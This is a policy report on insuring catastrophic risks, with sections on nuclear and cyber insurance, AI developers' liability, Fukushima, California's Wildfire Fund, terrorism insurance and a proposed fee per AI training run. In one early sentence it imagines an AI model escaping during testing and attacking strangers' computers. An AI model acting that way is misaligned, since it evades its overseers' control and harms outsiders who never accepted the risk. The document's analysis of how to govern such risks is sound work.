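The framework begins with how careful a firm would be without insurance. If liability and self-interest already gave the firm exactly the right incentive, insurance could only weaken it. Insurers can reduce harm overall only where firms would otherwise be too careless. A firm might be too careless because it couldn't pay for the damage or expects the government to rescue it. It might be rushing to beat a rival, or reluctant to fund safety research that competitors would copy. Its founders might also be overconfident.

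Trout expects insurers to have the most room to improve safety when catastrophes would hurt outsiders. Companies already have a commercial reason to fix faults that regularly annoy or injure customers. They have much less reason to prevent an AI model from escaping during testing and attacking strangers' computers, because customers may never see the risk. They also have few chances to learn from accidents that almost never happen.

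Whether insurers use that opportunity to reduce harm depends on the market. They put more effort into a few large policies than into thousands of small ones. A specialist insurer can afford its own engineers, and an insurer without competitors keeps more of the benefit from its research.

Whether insurers reduce harm also depends on the liability rule, because an insurer can lower its payments either by preventing accidents or by helping its customers win lawsuits. Strict liability makes legal maneuvering less useful. Under a negligence rule, an insurer that covered a whole industry might even resist safer methods, since courts could then expect every customer to adopt them.

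The framework is mostly theoretical and does not estimate the size of these effects. Studies of particular kinds of insurance have mixed results. Trout cites research in which compulsory insurance improved outcomes among oil and gas drillers, and other work in which insurance reduced leaks from storage tanks. He also cites evidence that car insurance made drivers less careful, and that insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes increased it. These findings fit his view that insurance does more good for severe accidents than for minor ones, but the studies cover such different industries that severity may not explain the different results.

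### Nuclear insurers and the operators' institute

American Nuclear Insurers is the only pool that provides liability insurance for US nuclear plants, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its engineers inspect plants to assess the risk and recommend improvements, supplementing inspections by the regulator and the industry's own institute (American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety*). An older account, *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in reducing occupational radiation exposure*, describes visits that focused on how plants were managed. The pool made these visits partly because workers exposed to radiation in their ordinary jobs might file claims, a far more likely loss than a meltdown.

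American Nuclear Insurers uses the inspectors' findings to give each plant an engineering rating, which can add a surcharge to its premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry's institute usually keeps private. This is good evidence that the insurers can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, but weaker evidence that the surcharge makes plants safer, because the average site pays only about $1.5 million a year for its liability cover.

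The insurers also seem to have judged the overall risk better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of operation per reactor, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. At that rate, today's 94 reactors would have such an accident about every four years, so either plants have since become much safer or the estimate was somewhat high. Core damage also does not always cause a large release of radiation, so the insurers' success does not mean that they know the odds of a $100 billion accident.

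A second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, has more direct influence over operators. It is a mutual that mainly covers utilities against damage to their own plants and the cost of shutdowns. The ratings agency AM Best describes the insurer's loss prevention program as effective and says it uses both staff and contract nuclear engineers. The mutual also requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident.

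The institute inspects plants and shares what it learns with operators. In his 1996 book *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees found that it relied heavily on peer pressure. When one utility ignored its repeated warnings, the institute took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Trout recounts that the chief executive and the chief operating officer both lost their jobs.

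Unlike the Price-Anderson pool, the membership rule gives the industry leverage over careless operators. But insurance was only one pressure on operators, who also feared that another accident would turn the public against all of them and knew that the government would step in if they failed to regulate themselves. Serious safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than 90%. Trout gives insurers much of the credit, but the regulator, the institute and the insurers were all inspecting the same plants, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

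### What happened in cyber insurance

Abraham and Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers mostly limit the carelessness that insurance itself creates. An insurer may persuade its customers to be more careful than other insured firms, but no more careful than they would have been without insurance. Trout cites other work that supports their doubts. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims, for example, have concentrated on teaching them to avoid lawsuits rather than on improving the workplace.

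Competition also discourages insurers from paying to make a customer safer, because a rival that spent nothing can offer that customer a lower premium the following year. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that mutuals and specialist insurers can overcome some of these problems, so they dispute little of the nuclear evidence.

Insurance against computer attacks best supports Schwarcz and Wolff's argument in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025). They trace this market to a 2002 California law that made companies report thefts of personal data. Victims began to sue, and companies bought insurance against the lawsuits. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. Officials hoped insurers would learn which defenses worked and reward companies that adopted them.

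Cyber insurers mostly relied on long questionnaires because they were competing in a fast-growing market and did not want to pay for detailed technical inspections. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication even though it had left some old accounts unprotected. Most insurers based the price on the company's revenue and industry, so better security did not reduce the premium.

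The insurers also had poor data. Companies kept many attacks secret, and attackers changed their methods when defenses improved. A surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020 and led to large premium increases. Some insurers were reluctant to collect better data because people suing their customers might obtain it. According to Trout, lawyers hired by insurers have even stopped investigators from telling a company what they found after an attack, because the findings could be evidence of negligence.

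Insurance can also encourage attackers. In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat argue that insurers' ransom payments help hackers fund more attacks, which increase demand for insurance. If insurance were compulsory, insurers would at least keep their customers if the danger shrank.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have begun to improve. Some now scan their customers' systems continuously, and insurers broadly agree on requiring a few defenses, including multi-factor authentication. He also points out that insurers have priced their policies well overall. In 2017 the NotPetya attack alone caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32 percent of what they collected in premiums. But that figure measures insurers' profitability and doesn't show whether their customers became safer. Insurers also protected themselves by limiting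 their cover and excluding many catastrophes, which doesn't prevent those catastrophes.

### Why nuclear and cyber insurance turned out differently

The two markets differ in several ways that Trout's framework treats as important. Insurance for advanced AI would share features with both.

| | Nuclear liability | Cyber | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Owners of 95 reactors | Businesses of every kind | A few leading developers and the many firms that use their models |
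| Insurers | One pool | Many competitors | Start-ups and a few specialists |
| How fast the danger changes | Slowly | Quickly, as attackers adapt | Quickly, with each new model |
| Liability | Strict, with one party paying | Often open to dispute | Largely unsettled |
| How insurers check | Visits by their own engineers | Mainly questionnaires, with some scanning | Could test the models directly |

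Nuclear insurers also work alongside a regulator that can shut down a plant, whereas cyber insurers worked for years without a general requirement that companies report attacks. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most.

A government could make AI insurance more like nuclear insurance by creating a single insurer and imposing strict liability, but it could not slow the pace of change in AI. Schwarcz and Wolff expect that insurers will be unable to price the risk accurately, because records of past losses would soon be out of date and even developers disagree about how to make their systems safe. Trout answers that insurers can test an AI system by trying to make it misbehave, which is much cheaper than testing how a reactor fails. Such tests would help with known weaknesses but would be less useful for dangers that appear only in a more capable model or after millions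 of people start using the system.

### Insurers' retreat from AI

For now, most insurers are trying to cover less AI risk. More than 60 insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI losses from business policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington policy research institute CSIS, cites an April 2026 report in The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests for such exclusions. Many older policies probably still cover AI because they date from before the technology became common, but insurers could add the exclusions at renewal.

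A few specialists sell AI cover, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance. Anthropic disclosed before its IPO that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover, as Sellers reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026). Anthropic's insurance had also not fully covered its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the company had promised to cover some of other parties' losses without limit. Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. The settlement is better evidence of a shortage of insurance, since it was far smaller than the disasters a catastrophe policy would have to cover.

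Insurers have understandable reasons to be cautious about generative AI. CSIS cites an assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, in which generative AI failed outright three of nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. Insurers do not know how large the worst loss could be or how often losses will occur, and they cannot see how their customers use and control the technology. Thousands of businesses may also rely on the same model, so one fault could produce claims from all of them at once.

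An exclusion does little to make anyone safer. It may discourage a business from using AI, but the business does not learn which precautions would make it insurable. A developer can also keep operating without the cover, because no law requires it to insure against catastrophes.

### Whether a trillion-dollar company can be judgment-proof

Developers can now pay much more than when Trout first argued for compulsory insurance. In his December 2025 article, he asked which of them could survive an unexpected bill of $20 billion, roughly the most he thought insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but he was less sure about Anthropic, for which he used a March 2025 valuation of about $60 billion. In November 2026, Anthropic raised about $81 billion from investors and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading (Associated Press,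 *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, still treats developers as judgment-proof because he is considering much larger disasters. He notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and that an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. His Noema article, *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, the damages would be $10 trillion.

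Both men can be right, since a company may be able to pay for one disaster and not another. Anthropic could probably pay $20 billion. Even if it could turn its entire market value into cash, it could cover only about 11 percent of a $16 trillion disaster. To pay for the $200 billion disaster used in earlier examples, it would need to raise about 11 percent of its market value, and it might not be able to. Much of that value consists of expected future profits, which might vanish if its model had caused the disaster. Employees could leave, and investors might refuse to provide more money.

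For the largest developers, insurance would add little to the money available to victims. A $20 billion policy would add only about 1 percent to what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading. All American property and casualty insurers together had a surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023, less than Anthropic's value. For a start-up worth $1 billion, the same policy would multiply the money available to victims by more than twenty. Trout therefore concluded that the risk of developers being unable to pay damages in full is not the main reason to make large ones insure. He now puts more weight on insurers' ability to counter the race between companies and the companies' overconfidence and neglect of safety research.

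### Insurance without liability

Liability insurance pays only when someone is liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, made this point after the working group suggested that insurance could by itself lead AI companies to take account of the harm they cause. If courts do not hold companies liable, insurers have no claims to pay and premiums no longer reflect the risk, even if the law requires every company to buy insurance.

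In the earlier example of the poisoned town, courts hold none of the five firms liable. Even if each firm carried a $1 billion policy, the victims would receive nothing. The policies would also cost almost nothing, however careless the firms were.

Weil and Arnold therefore want clear liability rules, especially for harm to people who do not use the product. They consider a tax on AI risk impractical because nobody can measure that risk in advance. But an insurer would have to measure it too. An insurer risks its own money and can change the price each year, which should help with accidents that occur fairly often. For a catastrophe that has never happened, an insurer could collect premiums for decades without finding out that its estimate was wrong.

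### A broad mandate and a narrow one

Lawmakers who wanted AI companies to insure would have to decide which companies and harms to include. Trout contrasts two designs.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| What the policy covers | Many kinds of harm, most of them small | Named catastrophes |
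| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Allowed | Not allowed for the named catastrophes |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including one the company owns | Only an independent insurer with a high financial rating |

Under the broad design, Trout expects insurers to compete by selling cheap policies and wait to learn about the risk from claims, much as cyber insurers did. They would exclude catastrophes where they could. The largest AI companies would use captives, which are insurers a company owns to cover itself. A captive has little reason to challenge its parent, and its money comes from the same business that might cause the disaster.

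The narrow design forces an insurer to think about catastrophes before one happens. Insurers told Trout that they might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of such cover for an annual premium of about 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit. He expects them to refuse to cover more than $500 million. He therefore suggests that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and, if that fails, compel insurers to share the risk through a joint company like American Nuclear Insurers.

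At the same rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. If the true chance of a claim were 1 in 1,000, the expected payout would be only $2 million, and nearly all the rest of the premium would be a charge for uncertainty. Weil sees some benefit in this charge, since developers could lower it by making their systems easier to evaluate. That would give developers a strong reason to be open if insurers could judge the evidence well, but otherwise they would pay the charge whatever they did.

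Trout argues that even a crude premium based on company size would discourage companies from expanding too quickly. This is true in principle, but $200 million a year would be a small expense for a company that had just raised $81 billion, and it seems unlikely to slow a race for a market worth trillions.

The policy limit also weakens the insurer's incentive to prevent the worst disasters. Once damage exceeds $2 billion, the insurer pays the same amount whether the total is $3 billion or $3 trillion. Weil acknowledges that raising the limit would eventually leave the insurer unable to pay in full too. He would require insurers to publish their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public regulation for dangers that premiums do not reflect.

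Weil also expects many precautions to reduce both insurable and uninsurable harm. Better protection against theft of a model, for example, could prevent an ordinary cyberattack as well as a catastrophe. This is plausible for security and monitoring, but less so for a costly decision to delay a more capable model if the only danger is a disaster far above the policy limit.

The insurer's strongest tool under the narrow design would therefore be its power to refuse cover. Suppose a developer could halve a 1-in-1,000 risk of a $200 billion disaster by spending $10 million a year. The insurer would save only $1 million a year in expected claims on its $2 billion policy. An outside insurer could still demand the precaution, since the developer would pay for it and could not legally operate without cover. A mutual would also have to consider its members' costs, so it might not insist unless the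 members feared, as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island, that one company's accident would ruin them all.

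## What happens when the fund is too small

When a disaster costs more than operators and insurers have arranged to pay, either someone else covers the difference or the victims bear it. Japan faced that choice after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, and California may face it over a wildfire in January 2025. The United States has a law for sharing the cost of a terrorist attack, but no attack has yet triggered it.

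### Fukushima

Japan puts no cap on what a nuclear operator owes. Under a 1961 law, the operator alone is strictly liable and must have a fixed sum ready for victims. In 2011 that sum was ¥120 billion per site (about $1.5 billion at the time). If the damage is greater, the government has to help the operator pay, but the law left the amount and terms of that help to parliament.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, TEPCO, could not have paid for the damage, even though it was Japan's largest electric company. The law excuses operators from liability after an exceptionally grave natural disaster, but the government refused to apply that exception. Private insurance excluded earthquakes, so even the first ¥120 billion came from the state, which insured that risk for a fee.

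Published costs of the accident vary because they include different things. The Japanese government's estimate of December 2023 came to ¥23.4 trillion.

| Cost | Trillion yen | Who is supposed to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to people and businesses | 9.2 | TEPCO and other nuclear operators, largely through electricity bills |
| Decontaminating land | 4.0 | The state, from selling its TEPCO shares at a profit |
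| Storing contaminated soil | 2.2 | The state |
| Dismantling the reactors | 8.0 | TEPCO |

Compensation is ¥9.2 trillion, about 40 percent of the ¥23.4 trillion total. That total is about $290 billion at 80 yen to the dollar, the approximate rate in 2011, but $160 billion at 145. The Congressional Research Service, citing media reports, puts damages to the public at more than $90 billion. This is well above ¥9.2 trillion at recent exchange rates, so it probably includes some decontamination costs or assumes a stronger yen.

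### Who has paid for Fukushima

In August 2011 parliament created a public corporation to get money to TEPCO's victims without bankrupting TEPCO. The government gives the corporation special bonds. When TEPCO needs money for compensation, the corporation cashes some of the bonds and gives TEPCO the money as a grant, so TEPCO does not have to record a debt that would make it insolvent. All of Japan's nuclear operators pay the corporation a yearly contribution, and TEPCO pays an additional one in years when it can afford to. The corporation passes these contributions to the treasury.

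The yearly contributions totalled ¥163 billion for much of the 2010s, about a third from TEPCO. At that rate, and without TEPCO's additional payments, the state would need 56 years to recover ¥9.2 trillion. The contributions resemble the retrospective premiums of American operators, except that the Japanese companies had never promised to pay them and learned only after the accident that they would share the cost.

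Most of the money comes from the operators' customers, because operators can count their contributions as a cost of supplying electricity. Since 2020, part of the charge has been included in grid fees, so customers of companies with no nuclear plants pay too. The government reasoned that everyone had used nuclear power for decades at prices that left out the cost of a major accident. It plans to collect this part, ¥2.4 trillion, over 40 years.

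So far, the state has supplied the cash and electricity customers have been paying it back. Taxpayers bear the interest and the cost of storing the soil. They may also end up paying for decontamination, because the state would have to sell its controlling stake in TEPCO, which it bought for ¥1 trillion in 2012, for about ¥5 trillion to cover the cost. TEPCO's shareholders lost most, but not all, of the value of their shares, and its banks did not have to write off their loans.

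### California's Wildfire Fund

California makes electric utilities pay for property that their equipment burns, even if they were careful. PG&E, the largest, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 because of fires in the two previous years. Wildfire claims also lowered the credit ratings of the other two large private utilities, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Sacramento shifted billions of dollars in future wildfire costs to consumers* (2019). In July 2019 the state created a fund to pay up to about $21 billion in claims from future fires. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the fund was meant to provide ten years of insurance while the utilities made their equipment safer.

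The utilities' shareholders owed the fund $7.5 billion at the start and $300 million a year for ten years. Customers pay the rest through a charge on their bills that raises $902 million a year until 2036. The state set each company's part of the $7.5 billion by multiplying the total by an "allocation metric" (Nossaman, *Landmark Legislation Creates New Wildfire Fund*). The metric depended mainly on how much of the land and power lines in areas of high fire danger was in each company's network, adjusted for precautions the company had already taken. A 2025 law set new shares for later contributions, and the California State Assembly's analysis lists those shares.

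| Utility | Share under the 2019 law | Share under the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| PG&E | 64.2% | 47.85% |
| Southern California Edison | 31.5% | 47.85% |
| SDG&E | 4.3% | 4.3% |

The new figure for PG&E and Edison is exactly the average of their old ones, so it looks more like a political compromise than a fresh estimate of risk.

After a fire, the utility covers the first $1 billion of the year's claims, and the fund reimburses it for the rest. State regulators later decide whether the utility acted prudently. If it didn't, it must repay the fund, but usually only up to 20 percent of its equity in its power lines and related equipment, which for Edison is about $4 billion. Critics thought this too lenient in 2019. The law also stopped regulators from considering a utility's past violations when they judged a fire, and Loretta Lynch, a former head of the regulator, told the Los Angeles Times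 that it was "as close to a blank check as it gets". The duty to repay gives utilities some reason to be careful. But if the fund paid $15 billion for one fire, Edison would repay little more than a quarter of that, even if regulators found that it had acted imprudently.

### The Eaton fire

On January 7, 2025, a fire started near Edison's power lines in Eaton Canyon, outside Los Angeles. It killed 19 people and destroyed about 9,400 buildings. In July 2026, Edison's chief executive told investors that "no other viable alternatives have appeared" to explain the fire, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Says Its Equipment Likely Associated With 2025 LA Fire* (2026). The official investigation was still unfinished in June 2026, but the fund covers the fire because settling a lawsuit over a fire is enough to make it eligible.

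The fund may not be large enough. Estimates of insured losses from the Eaton fire alone range from $7–12 billion, from risk modelers at Moody's, to $13.7–22.8 billion, from an actuary at the consulting firm Milliman, according to the council that oversees the fund (California Catastrophe Response Council, 2026). The fund had received $14.7 billion by June 2026 and can borrow against future customer charges. Its chief financial officer warned in May that the fire could use up the entire fund.

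Insured losses are only a rough guide to what Edison will owe. Two groups of insurers had settled for an average of 55 cents on the dollar. Another reported estimate puts insured losses at $15.2 billion, which would cost $8.4 billion to settle at that rate. But Edison also has to compensate people for deaths, injuries and uninsured property, and about 38,000 plaintiffs had sued by late October 2026 (DiGangi, 2026, *Lack of wildfire reform is having ‘dire and escalating impacts’*). The fund could plausibly run out, but its administrator says it is too early to know.

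If it does, PG&E will have paid heavily for another company's fire. Its shareholders will have contributed about $6.7 billion by 2028, while the fund has paid or reserved only about $1.3 billion for PG&E's own fires.

### The 2025 extension

In September 2025 California closed the original account to new fires and created a second one for fires that start later. The second account can raise up to $18 billion:

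- $9 billion from customers, between 2036 and 2045
- $5.1 billion from the utilities' shareholders, between 2029 and 2045
- $3.9 billion more from shareholders, over five years, if the account is likely to run out

This account was empty in mid-2026, and it will lapse if the administrator does not start the contributions by the end of 2028. If a large fire occurred in 2027, the state would therefore have to borrow against charges that customers will not start paying until 2036.

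The amount is also small compared with the $36 billion that a state study in April 2026 estimated a fund would need to have a 75 percent chance of lasting 20 years. But in their accounts for March 2026, Edison and PG&E assumed a 20-year life for the fund, and SDG&E assumed 25 years.

By the end of June 2026 the original account had paid $1.13 billion, all of it for two PG&E fires in 2019 and 2021, and nothing yet for the Eaton fire. Regulators were due to propose a decision in November on whether PG&E had acted prudently in those two cases, but could take six months longer. Depending on what they decide, PG&E will repay none, some or all of the money, and the fund could use whatever it gets back for the Eaton fire.

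In the summer of 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed reducing what utilities pay after fires because his administration feared that mounting costs would scare investors away. Insurers, consumer advocates and fire survivors objected that they would bear the costs instead, and Newsom dropped the plan in August (Kuang and Sumagaysay, 2026, *After weeks of pushback, Newsom drops his utility wildfire cost plan*). He and legislative leaders agreed on smaller changes, such as denying utility chief executives their bonuses in years when their companies cause fatal fires. At the end of October, Edison was still warning that waiting until 2027 for broader reform would be costly.

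### Terrorism insurance in the United States

The attacks of September 11, 2001, cost insurers more than $30 billion. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, then largely stopped covering terrorism, and ordinary insurers began to exclude it from business policies. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which it extended in 2019 to the end of 2027. Under the act, insurers have to offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the federal government promises to share the largest losses but charges nothing in advance for doing so.

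The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack and the year's insured losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its premiums from the previous year in the kinds of insurance that the program covers. Above that, the government pays 80 percent and the insurer 20 percent. If an insurer had premiums P and now has losses X, which are larger than its deductible, the government pays

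0.8 × (X − 0.2P).

An insurer with $5 billion in premiums and $3 billion in losses would pay $1.4 billion, and the government would pay $1.6 billion. Once total losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither has to pay for losses beyond that.

The Treasury gets money back by adding a surcharge to later business insurance policies across the country, including those of companies that never bought terrorism cover. The law requires it to recover its spending only up to the amount by which insurers' payments fell short of a threshold, which rises with their premiums. It must collect 140 percent of the spending it is required to recover. The table assumes a threshold of $50 billion and total deductibles of $10 billion for the smaller attack and $25 billion for the larger one.

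| Insured losses | Insurers pay | Government pays | Surcharge it must collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $14 billion | $16 billion | $22.4 billion |
| $100 billion | $40 billion | $60 billion | $14 billion |

The government makes a profit after the smaller attack. After the larger one, it has to recover only $10 billion of the $60 billion it paid, plus the extra 40 percent, and the Treasury decides whether to recover the rest. Taxpayers are therefore most exposed to the largest attacks.

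The surcharge depends on the size of a company's premiums and has little to do with its risk of being attacked. This probably does not matter much for safety, because a building's owner can do little to prevent terrorism. It would matter more for an industry whose own carelessness causes disasters. The program does at least make insurers think about losses that have not happened. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

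### An insurer that charges no premium

A government that will pay for a disaster is already insuring against it, even if it hasn't said so. Suppose nuclear operators have arranged $20 billion of cover, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that costs $70 billion. If the government would pay the other $50 billion, its expected cost is $50 million a year. It could charge the operators that amount instead of insuring them for free.

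Operators know that after an accident the government will not abandon thousands of people who have lost their homes, so they will not believe an announcement that there will be no rescue. The government can more easily stick to a fee, because it collects the fee in ordinary years and never has to turn victims away to do so.

A free rescue that only pays a bankrupt company's victims does not by itself make owners less careful, since they have already lost everything they could lose. Companies have less reason to be careful when a rescue also saves their owners and lenders, or lets them operate without insurance they would otherwise have had to buy. TEPCO's shareholders suffered heavy losses, but banks that lend to other Japanese utilities learned from its rescue that the state would probably protect them.

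Like an insurance premium, the fee would encourage care only if it fell when the operator reduced its risk. Setting the right fee is hard for the same reasons that private insurers refuse to cover these risks, but charging nothing amounts to estimating the risk at zero, which is surely less accurate.

The California study considers making the state's role explicit. According to the California State Senate, its options include a pool in which utilities insure themselves, with a state backstop for losses above the pool. Whether this would improve on the present fund depends mostly on how much the state would charge for the backstop.

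### The argument over caps

Supporters of liability caps argue that dangerous but useful industries could not get insurance or investment without them. An insurer can price a policy that pays up to $500 million, but it cannot responsibly sell one without a limit. Supporters also say that victims benefit because money reaches them sooner and more surely than through ordinary lawsuits. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) recounts that one of Congress's aims in 1957 was to make sure that money would be available to victims.

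Japan's experience counts against the first argument. Its companies built more than 50 reactors with no cap on their liability. They may have relied on the state's promise of help, but in that case the promise attracted the investment, and the state could have charged for it. Insurers do not need a cap on liability either, because they can limit how much their policies pay and leave the operator to pay the rest.

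Victims are paid quickly when money is ready and nobody has to prove fault. Edison's voluntary scheme for the Eaton fire makes offers an average of 36 days after a claim is substantially complete, even though there is no cap on what the company owes victims. By October 2026, people had accepted about 80 percent of the scheme's 2,900 offers (Dixon, 2026, *Why quick compensation hasn't replaced Eaton fire lawsuits*). But it had received claims for only a quarter of the properties with a destroyed building, partly because some owners thought they could get more in court, where the first trial is due in January 2027. A cap might speed up settlements where an unlimited claim could ruin the company and so gives it a reason to fight, but it would do so by giving some victims less.

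The main objection to caps is that the public bears the worst losses and receives nothing in return. Taxpayers bear these losses if the government steps in, and victims bear them if it does not.

California's arrangement seems better than a cap on liability in this respect. Edison's liability has no limit, so Edison still owes the remaining claims if the fund runs out. But investors want a higher return from a company that a single wildfire could bankrupt, and customers eventually pay for that. Unlimited liability also doesn't help victims once Edison's own money is gone.

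### Who waits and who goes short

When a fund is too small to pay every claim, the order of payment can matter as much as the fund's size. Suppose a fund has $10 billion, households have claims of $8 billion, and insurers that have already paid other households want $12 billion back. Paying households first covers their claims in full and leaves $2 billion for the insurers, while paying everyone the same share of what they claim gives households only $4 billion.

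| Rule | Households receive | Insurers receive |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, with insurers settling first | $0 | $10 billion |
| Everyone gets the same fraction | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| Households first | $8 billion | $2 billion |

Insurers are well placed under the first rule because they have lawyers and exact records of what they paid. In PG&E's bankruptcy they settled for $11 billion in cash. People who had lost homes or relatives had to claim from a trust that PG&E funded half in cash and half in its own shares, and after several years they had received about 70 percent of their approved claims. *Newsom Wildfire Recovery*, an opinion piece in the Santa Monica Daily Press (August 2026), defended the governor's plan as a way to put victims ahead of insurers and hedge funds, some of which buy insurers' claims after a fire. But if insurers are paid last, they are likely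 to charge homeowners more or leave fire-prone areas.

Limits on yearly contributions protect a pool's members from sudden bills that might bankrupt them, but they also make claimants wait, even when the pool can eventually pay in full. Suppose members owe $10 billion but need pay only $2 billion at the end of each year. If the pool pays claimants one after another, the first get their money after one year and the last after five. At 5 percent interest, a dollar of compensation is worth 95 cents on the day of the accident to the first group and 78 cents to the last. If everyone instead receives a fifth of their money each year, a dollar of compensation is worth 87 cents to each claimant.

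Somebody with good credit can remove the wait by lending money to the pool. Japan's government did this for TEPCO's victims, and California could do it by selling bonds. In May 2026 the Wildfire Fund also agreed to advance money to Edison so the company could settle early.

### One event that hits every member

Pools work because when one member has an accident, most of the others can still pay. Suppose 20 firms each have a 1 percent chance per year of causing $30 billion in damage, and each can contribute up to $2 billion. If the accidents are independent, there is a 98.3 percent chance that no more than one will happen in a given year. The pool can pay for one accident by collecting $1.5 billion from each firm.

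Now suppose all 20 firms use the same faulty part, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that it fails everywhere at once. The expected loss is still $6 billion a year, so a regulator that looked only at the average would charge the same as before. But a failure would now cause $600 billion of damage, and the firms would contribute at most $40 billion. The pool would pay less than 7 cents on the dollar, and even that assumes firms dealing with their own disasters could still pay into it. Adding more firms that use the same part would not help, because each would add $30 billion of damage but at most $2 billion in contributions.

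Members can also run short of money without having accidents themselves. After Fukushima, Japanese reactors shut down one by one for inspections and new safety rules, and from September 2013 to August 2015 none were running. Their owners were buying expensive fuel to replace the lost electricity while also paying for TEPCO's accident. They managed because the state had advanced the money, regulators let them charge customers, and the payments were spread over decades.

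American operators would face similar financial pressure. The Congressional Research Service calculates that an accident at three reactors on one site, as at Fukushima, would raise the liability cap to $47.8 billion, because the pool would owe its full amount for each reactor. Owners would owe almost $500 million for every reactor they have in the country. The limit on yearly payments applies to each accident separately, so they could owe $74 million per reactor in a single year, well above the $20 million to $50 million that companies could afford according to the draft report to Congress.

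California's three utilities are particularly poorly suited to pooling risk because they operate in one state, where the same drought or windstorm can threaten more than one of them. Charging their customers adds 11.5 million payers, but many of those customers live in areas prone to wildfire.

A pool can reduce this problem by including members that face different dangers, or by buying reinsurance from companies that insure many unrelated risks around the world. But reinsurers also limit what they cover, and after 2001 they withdrew when American insurers most needed them. A pool whose losses exceed its funds and reinsurance usually borrows and spreads the cost over many years, which requires a lender that the disaster has not also ruined.

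## Fees for losses that no one could compensate

After extinction, no one could lend to a fund or claim from it, so a charge paid in advance would work only as a tax on risk. The tax still gives firms a reason to be careful, and the government can spend the proceeds on prevention. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities for the harm they do to others.

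### A fee for each training run

Trout designed such a tax for AI in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. Developers of very large models would have to join a government program and pay a fee for each training run, the long computation that produces a model. In return, the government would indemnify them against disasters too large for private insurers. This would work much like the old federal guarantee for American reactors, as long as the government survived the disaster. Otherwise the indemnity would be worthless, and the fee would have been the only part of the program to have any effect.

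The program would work in four steps:

1. An agency chooses which disasters to price and estimates how much harm each would do.
2. About once a year, it surveys experts on how likely each disaster is. A typical question would be how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing is to cause a particular disaster within a given time.
3. It uses the answers to set a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey. The fee rises with effective compute, the number of operations in the training run multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms.
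4. A developer pays the fee before training a model, and may do so only if it took part in the last survey.

If the experts put the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from a certain run at 1 in 100,000, the fee would be $100 million.

Trout criticizes the fees that reactor operators once paid for their federal guarantee. Officials multiplied a plant's maximum power by a fixed number, so an operator could lower the fee only by building a smaller plant. A fee scale based only on computing would have the same flaw. Trout also mentions individual fees, which would solve this problem but require the experts to judge each developer's precautions.

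### Paying experts to be honest

Developers know more about their own models than the agency does, so Trout wants them to answer the survey along with independent experts. But the agency can't reward them later for having been right about extinction. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) lists global catastrophes among the cases where a reward after the event means nothing to the forecaster.

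Trout's solution is the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004. It pays respondents immediately, by comparing their answers with everyone else's. Each expert chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the experts will choose each one. An expert who chooses answer k scores

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

Here x̄ₖ is the share of experts who chose answer k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and yⱼ is this expert's own prediction for answer j. The first part is positive if the expert's answer is more common than the group predicted. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, and α sets its weight.

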